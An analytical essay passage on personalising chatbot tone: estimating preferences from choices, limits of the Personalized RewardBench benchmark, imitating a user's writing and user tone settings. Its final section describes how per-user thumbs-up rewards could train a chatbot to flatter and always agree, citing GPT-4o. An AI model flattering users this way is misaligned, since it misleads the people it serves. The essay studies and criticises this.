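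A developer can first estimate a user's preference from what most people like, then adjust the estimate as the user makes choices. Suppose 60 per cent of all users prefer warm answers, and the developer gives this figure the same weight as ten choices by the user. If the user then picks the brisk answer four times in a row, the estimated probability that they will prefer a warm one falls to 6/14, or 43 per cent. In a Bradley–Terry model, the warm answer's score goes from 0.41 points above the brisk answer's to 0.29 below it.

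*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular person. It uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and with a list of about five things that the user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that provided those things and one that avoided them. The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.94 per cent, and Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle with personalisation.

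That figure is easy to misread, because the reward models were given only the question and the two answers. Without information about the user, they could beat chance only if the personal lists overlapped with what people want in general. The rejected answers were also slightly worse overall, with human raters giving them 0.27 to 0.67 points less, out of 5, for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. The most accurate judge was Gemini 3 Flash, which had written all the answers.

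The more informative tests are those in which the models did get information about the user:

- When the researchers added up to ten relevant items from the user's past questions, accuracy fell.
- When they trained another model to turn that history into a list of likely wants, accuracy recovered and was often higher than with no information.
- When they used the user's real list, accuracy was nearly perfect.

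Recognising an answer that gives a person what they want therefore seems fairly easy, but working out what they want from their history is much harder. HUMAINE is consistent with this, since people's past choices did little to predict which chatbot they would prefer.

It isn't clear how far this applies to tone. Ma and colleagues checked that style alone didn't reveal the right answers, so their benchmark mostly tests other things that users want. A personal criterion such as "mention the cost" is easier to check than "don't fuss over me", so the results for tone could be worse even with the user's real list of criteria.

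It is also unclear whether a reward model that scores higher on the benchmark produces a better chatbot. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to train a small language model, then compared the ranking of the resulting models with the reward models' ranking on the benchmark. The correlation was 0.37, which could easily be due to chance with only six reward models. They describe the benchmark as a faithful predictor, and it did predict better than two earlier ones.

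### Imitating a person's writing

A sample of the user's own writing might be a good substitute for their choices for some tasks. Many people ask a chatbot to draft an email that sounds like them. Their earlier emails are a reasonable ground truth for this, and a reward could score how closely the draft resembles those emails.

The last row of the earlier table shows how unreliable that score would be. When both texts came from an AI and only one imitated the writer, GPT-4.1 picked the imitation 67.8 per cent of the time, and its small lead over word overlap could be due to chance. Some small models did much worse. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 15.7 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing, even when the two texts came from different writers and sources.

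The 67.8 per cent may not be due entirely to the judges. Jangra and colleagues counted the imitation as the right answer because the AI had seen a sample of the person's writing, but they acknowledge that the imitation may not have captured the style. If some imitations were no closer to the person's writing than the ordinary AI text, even a perfect judge would often have had to guess. Asking people which text is closer may not help much, because they disagree about style too, as Lai and colleagues' raters did.

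A more basic objection for a chatbot's own answers is that people don't necessarily like to be written to the way they write to others. An accountant who sends three-word emails might still appreciate a kind sentence when their own tax return is late.

### Letting people choose

The simplest way to learn what tone someone wants is to ask. By January 2026, ChatGPT users could choose a base style and tone in their settings and separately adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use.

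Letting people choose a style setting avoids much of the problem of having little data about each person, because the developer learns their preference at once. Inferring it from their choices between answers takes longer. Suppose someone prefers brisk answers seven times in ten. The chance that they pick the brisk answer most of the time is 78 per cent over three choices and 92 per cent over eleven. If they prefer brisk answers only six times in ten, the chance over eleven choices is still just 75 per cent. The developer would need many more comparisons to learn about length and formality as well, and still more to learn how the person's taste changes with the situation.

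Letting users set the tone also gives raters a narrower question. Once a user has asked for more warmth, nobody has to decide whether people in general prefer it. But the developer still needs people to judge which of two answers is warmer, so that the reward makes the model warmer when the user turns the setting up. Raters may well agree more about that than about which answer is better. If they don't, the setting will seem broken to some users.

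A tone setting also stays the same when the user's needs change, so someone who chose a playful tone in January could get a joke about their late tax return in April. Training for warmth can also make a model less accurate, so a developer should test accuracy at each level of warmth, not only at the default.

Some people also have no settled preference to report, since people often change their verdicts when they judge the same answers again. A user who picks "professional" on the first day and never opens the menu again may have expressed a lasting taste or a passing mood. Asking again occasionally and giving recent choices more weight would help.

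### When the user wants flattery

Personal rewards could repeat OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o for individual users. A person who gives a thumbs-up whenever the chatbot agrees with them would gradually get one that always agrees, and no other users' votes would counteract this. Some people would like that, as did the users who approved of the GPT-4o update before its release.

The revised Spec deals with part of this by distinguishing what users ask for from what the model guesses they would like to hear. A user who asks for the best case for their business plan can get it, but the model shouldn't infer from a user's excitement alone that they want to hear only the good points. A reward based on thumbs-up ratings would tend to teach the model to ignore this distinction, because an excited user may give the uncritical answer a thumbs-up whether or not they asked for it.

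The Spec also warns against the opposite mistake, in which a model decides what a person really wants. In one example, which Mowshowitz quotes, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has made.

Explicit requests are harder. A model has no good reason to refuse "Be nice to me about this, I feel awful," which is a request about tone. But "Just tell me the penalty stops growing after a month" is a request for a false statement about money, and no warmth setting should permit it. A request like "Tell me my plan is brilliant, I'm pitching it in ten minutes" falls between the two. The person knows what they are asking for, so the praise is closer to a pep talk than a deception. A developer could reasonably let the model give it, but shouldn't record the thumbs-up that follows as evidence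 that this person wants every plan called brilliant.
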